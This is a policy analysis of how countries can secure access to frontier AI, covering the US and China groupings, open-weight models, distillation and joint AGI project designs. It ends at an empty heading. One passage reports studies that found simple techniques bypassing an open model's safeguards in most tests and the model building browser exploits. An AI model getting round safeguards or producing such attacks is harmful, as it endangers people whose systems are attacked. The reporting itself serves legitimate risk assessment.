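Kazakhstan has good economic reasons to keep its ties with both the United States and China. Earlier in 2026 its government signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. The two figures are hard to compare, since the first is a ceiling for a project not yet built and the second is one year's investment across the economy, but neither is small for a country of Kazakhstan's size. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the Shanghai conference where Xi announced WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)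 reports that he praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading institution in global AI.

In October the State Department told the Associated Press that no country can count as a trusted Pax Silica partner if it is "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now associated with Harvard's Davis Center, told the AP that Kazakhstan was in a "very precarious spot" and did not want a binary choice.

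How precarious this position is depends on two things the State Department left unclear. It did not define substantive engagement. Signing the agreement of an organisation that does not yet operate may not count, but ratifying it, paying into it or adopting its technical standards might. The department also referred to partners in Pax Silica, so its warning may not cover countries that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement. If Kazakhstan never signed the Pax Silica declaration, it has no membership to lose.

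Kazakhstan could still lose the data centres, because the United States can delay or refuse licences for advanced chips without expelling it from any grouping. A data-centre valley would be of little use without Nvidia's chips. This threat is more serious for Kazakhstan than the loss of a title, but no public evidence shows that Washington has made it.

### Which countries can bargain with both sides

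A country can bargain with both powers if each wants something from it and believes the country could turn to the other. Kazakhstan meets both conditions. Its electricity is more attractive because data centres have become politically contentious in the United States, and its minerals are useful to any chip industry.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom the Associated Press also interviewed, calls such places "swing countries". He says the two governments' tones differ because Washington already has a strong network of allies and can set conditions, while Beijing has to build an alternative coalition and so has to court people. This gives an uncommitted country more freedom in dealing with China than with the United States. It can join WAICO and still buy American chips without offending Beijing, but after the October statement it cannot be sure that the reverse is true.

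Close American allies have less freedom than their wealth suggests. Japan and South Korea have technology that both sides want, but they rely on the United States for their defence. Moving towards Beijing would put far more than AI at risk, so Washington has little reason to believe a threat to do so. They can still bargain within the alliance. The Netherlands did this by staying out of the declaration. It could do so because no other company can replace ASML, so the United States has to keep asking for Dutch cooperation.

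American sanctions cut Russia and Iran off from the best chips and models, so they cannot credibly tell Beijing that they will buy elsewhere. They may still get good terms from China, but only if it chooses to offer them.

The poorest countries are the least able to play one grouping against the other. Pax Silica recruits governments that fill a gap in the supply chain, so Togo or Lesotho may never receive an invitation. They can join WAICO, which takes any state, but China would lose little if they left. A vote in the Council could be worth more to them than bargaining, provided the Council controls a budget.

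A government can also lose its bargaining power over time. It has the most before it chooses its chips, trains its staff and moves its records onto one system. Afterwards, the supplier knows how much switching would cost. A country like Kazakhstan would do well to get written commitments on chip deliveries, or on notice before a cut-off, while both groupings are still competing for it.

### The groupings on the five tests of fair access

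| Test | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Members can buy the best public American models, as most non-members can. No claim on restricted versions | Members can use Chinese open-weight models, as anyone can. These usually trail the best closed ones |
| Delay | Usually none for public models, no agreed date for restricted ones | Until a Chinese developer chooses to publish |
| Price | Commercial price, with official help in buying | Little or nothing for the weights, but no promised compute to run them |
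| Withdrawal | Washington can stop hosted services and further chip sales, even to members | Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but developers may stop publishing new ones |
| Say in decisions | No known vote on American models or export rules | A seat on the Council, which has no known power over Chinese developers |

On the first four tests, the results depend almost entirely on the supplier and hardly at all on membership. For ordinary uses of AI, the world is not yet divided into blocs. Businesses in Brazil and Kenya, both founding members of WAICO, can still buy the newest public American models. They can also download Chinese models, as can a firm in Sweden.

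Membership in either grouping does more to bring related benefits than to secure access to the models themselves. Joining Pax Silica may bring a chip factory or a faster answer from the Commerce Department, and joining WAICO may bring scholarships. For some governments these benefits will be reason enough to join, but they do not protect a hospital or a power company from losing the model it relies on.

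The groupings would become full blocs if either power made access to models or chips conditional on loyalty. The State Department's October statement is a step in that direction because it sets a condition for partnership, but it does not specify what a country would lose by failing to meet it. If the penalty were losing access to chips, many members of WAICO would have to reconsider their membership, since nothing China has promised them could replace large numbers of Nvidia's processors.

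### The case each government makes

The American argument begins with competition. President Trump said in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, wins", and on this view the countries that produce the chips, minerals and machines should make sure they win together. Officials also want to reduce dependence on supplies that a rival could cut off to apply pressure. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Trust between partners matters because one that works closely with both sides could become another route for protected technology to leak.

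This is a reasonable argument for being careful about who handles advanced chips or unpublished designs, but a much weaker one for objecting when a country joins an organisation that runs training courses. A Kazakh civil servant can attend a seminar in Shanghai without exposing Nvidia's designs. A narrower rule barring partners from passing on particular technologies would protect the same secrets and leave partners free to learn from anyone.

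The main criticism of Pax Silica is that the United States asks for lasting commitments but makes few of its own. Members are to invest, open their mines and choose trusted suppliers, while Washington keeps full discretion over chips and models. The Atlantic Council, which is sympathetic to the project, doubts that members will truly commit unless they see value in it "beyond the next three years". It also notes that the coalition depends on minerals from non-members, since Australia and India cannot supply enough. It recommends a fund to build refineries in these non-member countries, so that they earn more than the price of raw ore. That would give some poorer countries a reason to join and some bargaining power.

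Beijing presents its approach as the open alternative. Xi described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, and the Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that "AI should not be owned by major countries". China Daily quoted an official named Zhou in June as saying that China shares its technology through open source and rejects closed development and technological monopolies. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave the project some credibility by attending the launch. He argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

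This argument has substance. Chinese companies publish strong models, and WAICO has given 38 governments a place in an AI organisation, including many that had not been invited to join Pax Silica. China also has an interest in the argument, because American export controls keep its firms from buying the best chips, and an open market would help both them and Kenya.

Critics worry that China will set WAICO's agenda, even if other members have a say in its discussions. SESEC notes that most members have little AI industry of their own, and it leaves open whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice. Those standards could spread without being imposed. If Chinese instructors train a country's engineers on Chinese models, and its ministries then write their purchasing rules around what the engineers know, other suppliers will find it hard to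 compete. A country can avoid this by accepting the training but insisting on standards that several suppliers meet. This requires independent experts, and countries often join because they lack them.

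## How far open-weight models can stand in for frontier access

A country that does not want to depend on a foreign supplier's goodwill can download an open-weight model. In December 2026 the best one was about three months behind the best closed model on general tests, which is close enough for most office work. Whether open-weight models can replace frontier access depends on how much they cost to run, how far they trail in the tasks a government cares about most, and whether developers keep releasing them.

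### What a download includes

A ministry running a downloaded model on its own machines could have worked through the June 2026 suspension without interruption, and it can keep its documents on site. Its engineers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on local material, such as national statutes or text in a language the developer neglected.

Downloading an open-weight model does not give a country chips, later versions or the knowledge needed to make another model. Mozilla's report *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A country can alter such a model, but it can't rebuild it or check what it was trained on. A Swiss public consortium has shown that fuller openness is possible by publishing the weights, data and training code of its national model.

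Running an open model is often harder than finding a good one. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers about open models, 27 per cent named computing costs as a problem and 24 per cent named maintenance and updates, while only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough.

### The cost of serving a national administration

The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It has 3 trillion parameters, or weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A rough calculation shows what an administration of 100,000 officials would need to run it.

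The model fills 1,500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression. Holding the weights alone takes 19 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A group of 32 chips, or four standard servers, would leave about 1,000 gigabytes for conversations in progress. If each conversation takes four gigabytes, one group can serve about 250 people at once. If one official in twenty is waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, the administration needs 20 groups, or 640 chips.

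Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent. The yearly cost below is based on that price and on assumed figures for power and staff.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and building | 640 H100s at $50,000 each, replaced every four years | $8 million |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1 million |
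| Staff | 20 engineers at $150,000 each | $3 million |
| Total | | $12 million, or $120 per official |

Hosted access to the same model would be cheaper. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. If each official sends 100,000 tokens and receives 10,000 on each of 220 working days, the government pays $66 per official, or $6.6 million a year in total. Its own system costs nearly twice as much, partly because the chips are idle at night, but most governments of that size could afford it. For the extra $5.4 million, the government keeps its documents in the country and cannot lose the service because of a decision in Beijing or Washington.

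The estimate depends heavily on use. AI agents that work for hours on a task consume far more tokens than a person asking questions. With ten times the use, the administration would need 6,400 chips, which would cost $320 million upfront. A poor country would struggle to raise that, and it might also need an American export licence for the chips.

A cheaper option is to run a model that fits on a single server or chip. According to Mozilla, the best single-server model in September scored ten points below the leader on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best single-chip model scored 23 points below. The leading models scored between 53 and 58 on the index in October. A government could also rent chips from a domestic cloud company, whose other customers would help keep them busy.

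Open weights help even countries that never run a model themselves, because several companies can offer the same one. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it was short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations serve the model on their own chips. If one host runs short of capacity, customers can then switch to another that offers the same model.

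### How far behind open models are

Analysts usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by the time since the best closed model first performed as well as the best open one does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

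The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind the developers' unreleased models may be longer.

In cybersecurity, the published lag is about twice as long, at 6-7 months. Lee and Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It scored 160 on their index of cyber tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, and the leading closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

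Much of the difference between the cybersecurity lag and the general lag may come from timing, rather than from open developers being especially weak in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry published their figure nearly three weeks before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. If its weights came out on 27 July, as Moonshot had planned, it was about 176 days behind by mid-October. Unless a better open model had appeared by then, the general lag was also close to six months.

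Other tests of cyber skills give mixed results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found a shorter lag in cyber than overall for one model, GLM-5.2, which it judged similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall but to one from February 2026 in cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag at four months from January to May 2026, which, set against AISI's range, suggests a longer lag in cyber. The cyber gap may well be somewhat longer than the general one, but the evidence does not show that it is reliably twice as long.

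Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions, and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a score gained that way is weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

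Closed models also do better on tests closer to office work. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and drafting short reports. No model reliably met its standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks, where closed ones did best. Mozilla found that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work graded by experts. This means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time, which is a clear advantage but one a ministry could manage without.

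### Why the supply may not last

A country that relies on open models needs a steady supply of new ones, and that supply depends mainly on a few Chinese companies. If they had stopped publishing, the best new alternative in early December would have been Ergo, which was about three months further behind the frontier.

Governments might block some open-weight releases because they are dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 can write complete cyberattacks on its own. In the study's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, but an experiment by Epoch AI supports the main concern. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on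 six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

A developer that discovers misuse of its closed model can block the technique or suspend the model. It can do neither once it has published the weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards. But the cyber skills that make a model dangerous also help defenders, including those in countries that could not get Mythos. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers publish weights only after showing that a model is safe enough, and restrict access to the others. This would probably keep models for ordinary office work open but restrict those with the strongest cyber skills, so open models would fall further behind in cybersecurity, where many governments most want to keep up.

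Washington has so far not imposed a ban. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that it had "debated a ban and declined it". An American ban could stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but it would not directly bind Moonshot. Beijing could restrict Chinese developers. It promotes open-source AI abroad, including through the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it also has a reason for restrictions, because a model that can attack American networks can attack Chinese ones too. Its export rules offer a precedent, having required a licence since 2020 for some algorithms of the kind that recommend videos on TikTok.

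Developers may also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons. Open release helps a company that is short of chips spread its model, but it becomes less attractive once the company has enough chips to serve its customers and would rather not compete with other hosts for them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a paid service for twelve days before releasing the weights. The model's price matches that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison, so it no longer undercuts every American rival. A longer delay before each release would let Moonshot earn more from its own service, but countries waiting for the weights would fall further behind.

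### The dispute over distillation

American developers and officials might also slow open models by blocking distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is cheaper than discovering the same methods independently, and it requires only ordinary hosted access to the stronger model.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

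The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each account suits the people giving it, and neither is backed by published data.

Test scores offer a little evidence about how much distillation contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when it launched, above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53, and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. A model that merely imitated one of the three it beat would be unlikely to outscore it. But a developer can combine the strengths of several models and add its own training, so distillation could still have contributed a lot.

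If the American official is right, blocking distillation would make the lag grow with each new generation of models. But distillation would be hard to block. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can count and stop chips, while distillation leaves almost no trace. Developers could limit each customer's queries or check identities more strictly, but honest customers abroad would bear much of the inconvenience.

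### When an open model is enough

How much a country loses by using an open model depends on more than the lag in months. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), uses two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the lead of the best systems over cheaper alternatives. The two are connected, because a country loses more from a three-month lag when models improve quickly.

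The pace of progress and the size of the gap combine to give four scenarios, which determine how well open models would serve a country. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy, developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States restricts access to the best models. Judging by their names, the other three scenarios are fast progress with a small gap (Transform or Die), slow progress with a large gap (Tiered Access), and slow progress with a small gap (Adopt for Advantage).

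| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Whether open models suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Yes, for nearly every use, and an old copy stays useful for years |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Yes, if the country can install new versions quickly and has chips to run them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | For routine work, but not where the best models have a decisive advantage |
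| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | For routine work only, and security agencies fall further behind each year |

Progress is fast in late 2026, but for translation, summarising and much programming, frontier models have only a small advantage over open-weight ones. For these uses, a government can plan for the Transform or Die scenario and spend its money on chips and training. In cyber defence, an agency may be six months behind an attacker with the newest model, which is closer to the Chokepoint World scenario. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of that scenario in the June suspension. They recommend that countries find a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off, because this is useful in almost every scenario. But few countries can offer anything as scarce as ASML's machines.

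The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI advises the United Nations. Its second thematic brief, published in November 2026, describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. The panel considers the effect of frontier models on national productivity uncertain, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel recommends choosing technology to fit the problem, and says a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. It adds that data attracts the least investment, even though it can be reused more widely than anything else a country might pay for.

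Good evidence supports this approach in some fields. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* notes documented benefits from specialised systems in health and agriculture. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones without a signal. A frontier model would add little to that service and would need an internet connection.

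The panel also reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get past the safety protections more easily. Frontier access does not solve this problem. UNIN describes tests written with native speakers as a way for countries to find such failures. With an open model, local engineers can then try to correct them, while customers of a hosted model mostly have to wait for the developer. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) likewise describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

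The panel's advice is least helpful for national security. A health ministry can test an open model on last year's records and keep using it if it works, even if newer models have since been released. A cyber-defence agency has to find flaws before attackers do, so a model that was good enough may be inadequate six months later. An open model gives the agency a useful backup if hosted access stops, but it cannot replace the newest closed models.

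## How a joint project would divide ownership, votes and access

Hosted access, membership of a grouping and open-weight models all leave the main decisions about a frontier model to its developer and the developer's government. A joint project would give other countries a say in those decisions. How much say they would have depends on details that many proposals leave out, such as who may join, who pays, how votes are counted and what countries outside the project receive.

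### What "CERN for AI" has meant

Supporters often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the physics organisation near Geneva whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators. People have used the name for at least four things: a research laboratory, a safety institute, a shared data centre and a builder of frontier models.

The first form of joint project to be proposed was a research laboratory. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for one to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted an international collaboration on CERN's scale, with scientists from many disciplines, generous funding for basic research and results that the whole world could use. Such a laboratory could do this research without having the best AI model.

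Marcus later linked the idea to AI safety, as others have. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. It would have its own compute and engineers but would study other developers' models, with their agreement. Chatham House discusses a "CERN for AI" as a way to coordinate safety research across countries. Such a body would not supply anyone with a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* gives that task to a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative". It questions whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes would, because those countries face many other obstacles to benefiting from AI.

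Sharing compute is a more modest aim. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that countries could split the cost of a large chip cluster, and perhaps of chip factories. The European Union is already moving in this direction. It invited bids for seven "gigafactories" for training AI in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to treating CERN as a model for shared compute. He pointed out that governments founded CERN to advance fundamental science, not simply to pool money for ever bigger facilities.

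The most ambitious joint project would build frontier models itself. The closest that governments have come to launching one is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which seven European countries announced in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private effort to advance sovereign European research. EFAI is a non-profit with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion and gives an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

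Governments that build a frontier model together have to settle who controls it, which they don't have to do to share a data centre or a safety institute.

### Who may join, who pays and who may build

The designs for a joint builder differ most over whether anyone else could still train a frontier model. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train a model with more than about 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Signatories would require cloud companies to block larger training runs and would deny advanced chips to countries that did not sign.

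Any country could join MAGIC, and the United States and China might launch it together. But only scientists who passed strict security checks would see its most advanced research, and its staff would vet results before sharing them, even with member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for votes or payments, so it is unclear whether a small member would have any power over the world's only frontier developer. *Taking control* (2023), a later statement of the plan, makes MAGIC responsible both for building advanced AI and for preventing others from developing it illegally.

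Hausenloy and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also mention a looser network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They concede that a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research. However, a network would have more sites to guard and more directors to coordinate.

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most detailed design, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. Taiwan could join only later,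 because MacAskill thinks that leaving it out at first would make China more likely to join.

Members of this project would need its permission to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. Half of its data centres would be in the United States.

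MacAskill thinks a United Nations project would be more legitimate than this one and more likely to include China. He also thinks it would be less feasible, because it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage wants a civilian project that begins with a few countries and companies and grows. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says members would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then pool their resources to train much more capable models. He does not propose a legal monopoly, but he expects the combined project to get so far ahead that a small rival could not catch up by cutting corners.

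The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI development to private companies. Under his Open Global Investment model, people, companies and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI developers, probably American. No foreign country could own more than perhaps 20 per cent of a company. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign owners to sell.

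Owning many shares would not necessarily bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote, a share in a second class has 10 and a share in a third has 1,000. If the founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Foreign investors could therefore receive most of the profits and still be outvoted on every decision.

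| Design | Members | Whether others may build | Funding | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | No | Member states, no formula | No rule given |
| Network of laboratories | Fewer than ten coordinated laboratories | No, as a variant of MAGIC | No formula | No rule given, but each laboratory directs its own research |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | Only with permission | In proportion to ownership | By ownership, with 52 per cent for the United States |
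| UN-led project | Potentially every UN member | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, with a risk of deadlock in the Security Council |
| Brundage's civilian project | A small coalition of countries and companies that grows | Yes | Pooled, details left open | Wider consent for more important decisions |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can afford shares | Yes, unless governments back a single company | Private and state investors | By number and class of shares |

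In practice, which countries join could depend on what they can afford. In MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing receive 10 per cent of the project free, so the buyers of the other 90 per cent have to cover the whole cost. If every buyer pays the same price per point, a $100 billion project would cost the United States $58 billion and the eight other founders $17 billion in total, or about $2 billion each. Later buyers would pay the remaining $26 billion. But MacAskill expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At that price, the eight founders would owe about $167 billion in total.

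Other plans are far cheaper. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign's plan for a laboratory that states and citizens would govern together, proposes an initial endowment of at least $15 billion. Since $15 billion is less than half the cost of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, the laboratory would need much more money to compete at the frontier.

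### Who can pass and block decisions in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan divides ownership into 100 points. The United States gets 52, the eight other founders share 15, all countries in good standing share 10, and later members can buy the remaining 23 in stages. Each point carries one vote, except that companies and individuals cannot vote with the points they buy.

Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States can pass or block any of these alone, and the other members can do neither, even if they all agree.

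Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which values to train into a model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights.

If countries buy all 23 points on sale, all 100 points will carry votes. A major decision would then need 66.7 votes, 14.7 more than the United States has. The eight other founders have 15 votes, just enough to bring the total to 67. If one founder with an average holding of 1.9 points refused, the United States would need votes from other countries. It could also win with five founders, who together would have about 9.4 votes on average, and 5.3 votes from elsewhere.

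The United States can block any major decision alone, because everyone else has only 48 votes combined. Four of the other founders can also block a decision, even though they have only about 7.5 votes together, because at most five founders would then be in favour. The countries outside the founding group cannot block a decision by themselves, because they have 33 votes and would need slightly more than 33.3.

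The main check on the United States is therefore the need for six founders to agree. Canada, New Zealand, the Netherlands and South Korea could together stop it from releasing a model, but they might hesitate because all four depend to some degree on American military power.

If companies bought all 23 points, only 77 would carry votes. The United States, with 52, would then have 67.5 per cent of the votes. That is more than two-thirds, so it could pass the vote test alone, but it would still need five other founders to agree.

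More generally, if V is the number of points that carry votes, the United States passes the test alone whenever 52/V is at least two-thirds, which means whenever V is 78 or less. This would be the case when the project starts, because it sells the 23 points in stages and only 77 exist before the first sale. Members may well make some of their most important decisions in that period, such as which company to hire. Once all 23 points are sold, the United States could pass the test alone only if companies had bought at least 22 of them, which may be unlikely.

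The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix makes the problem much worse because it omits the founders' condition, so a major decision needs only two-thirds of the vote share. Its list of major decisions is also longer and includes hiring the developer, excluding a would-be member, judging whether a non-member is in good standing and amending the treaty. The United States could make all of these decisions alone until other countries had bought more than one point, and it could use that time to amend the treaty to make its power permanent. The omission is probably an oversight, since one of the plan's main aims is to keep any single country from controlling the technology.

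It is also unclear whether all of the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes. The treaty makes votes proportional to ownership, which suggests that they do. But it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive on top of those for non-members, which suggests that non-members have no vote. If they have none, the American position would be stronger still, as the table shows for the case in which non-members hold all 10 points.

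| Who has bought the 23 points | Whether the 10 points carry votes | Points with votes | American share | Votes the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The treaty would fix most of this if it restored the founders' condition and required 66.7 of all 100 points for a major decision, even when some points are unsold or carry no vote. The United States would then need 14.7 votes from others from the first day. MacAskill also wants to give the founders a check outside the voting system by dividing the encrypted model weights among them and giving each founder's leaders a way to shut down the data centres.

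### What countries outside the project would receive

In "Intelsat for AGI", a non-member country is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained large models without permission and has not attacked members. It gets cheap but restricted hosted access, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that loses good standing loses all of these and is shut out of AI-related trade.

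This does well on price but badly on protecting countries from losing access and giving them a say in decisions. The treaty does not list the price of hosted access or the limits on its use as major decisions, so the United States could presumably set both by simple majority. A non-member that lost access could not fall back on its own hardware, because the treaty lists the ability to buy frontier chips, "H100s or better", among the benefits for members. For example, a non-member government with 100,000 officials could not buy the 640 H100s it would need to run the strongest open-weight model for them.

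Brundage describes several levels of access for the rest of the world. People everywhere could use the most capable model remotely, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests, and could use weaker versions more freely. The project could also install models in secure data centres abroad and publish the weights of some weaker ones. A country could use the best model for hard problems and a local copy for services that must not stop. Brundage leaves open who would earn money from these arrangements, and which decisions would need a majority and which would need a consensus.

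Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to share scientific results first, such as new medical treatments. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. Members would later receive a share of the economic gains from general-purpose systems, if the project judged those systems safe. Until then, member countries would give up training their own advanced models, with no firm date for getting anything comparable in return.

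Under Open Global Investment, owning shares would not guarantee access. A foreign government that owned 20 per cent of Anthropic would still have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The case for building together

The main argument for a joint project is that it would reduce racing. Several companies now have models of similar strength, and any of them that pauses to study a safety problem risks falling behind. Brundage argues that a single project with a large lead could take its time. It would also bring together the best security and safety engineers, who now work for separate companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other large AI company were willing, he replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis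 on the future of AI*, 2026).

The interviewer's condition matters because a joint project slows the race only if the leading developers join it or stop. A new laboratory that competes with them adds another competitor. "Intelsat for AGI" proposes a project that would end the race among companies in member countries, but not necessarily the race with China. The project would also speed up development at first, because MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts this in exchange for a lead that would let the project slow down later, when models are more dangerous. This is risky because members might find it hard to stop after spending so much to get ahead.

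Brundage also appeals to legitimacy, arguing that because everyone is exposed to the risks of highly capable AI, everyone should share in its benefits, and its developers should answer to more people than their shareholders or one country's citizens. An international treaty would also make benefit sharing more likely than a purely American project would, because other governments could demand it before signing.

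Foreign partners could also act as a check on the state that hosts the project. MacAskill worries that a single government with control of AGI could become a dictatorship or dominate other countries. He expects each partner in a coalition to insist on safeguards for fear of losing power to the others. They have to get those safeguards into the treaty before they hand over their money, engineers and chip-making equipment, when the host most needs their agreement.

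### The case against

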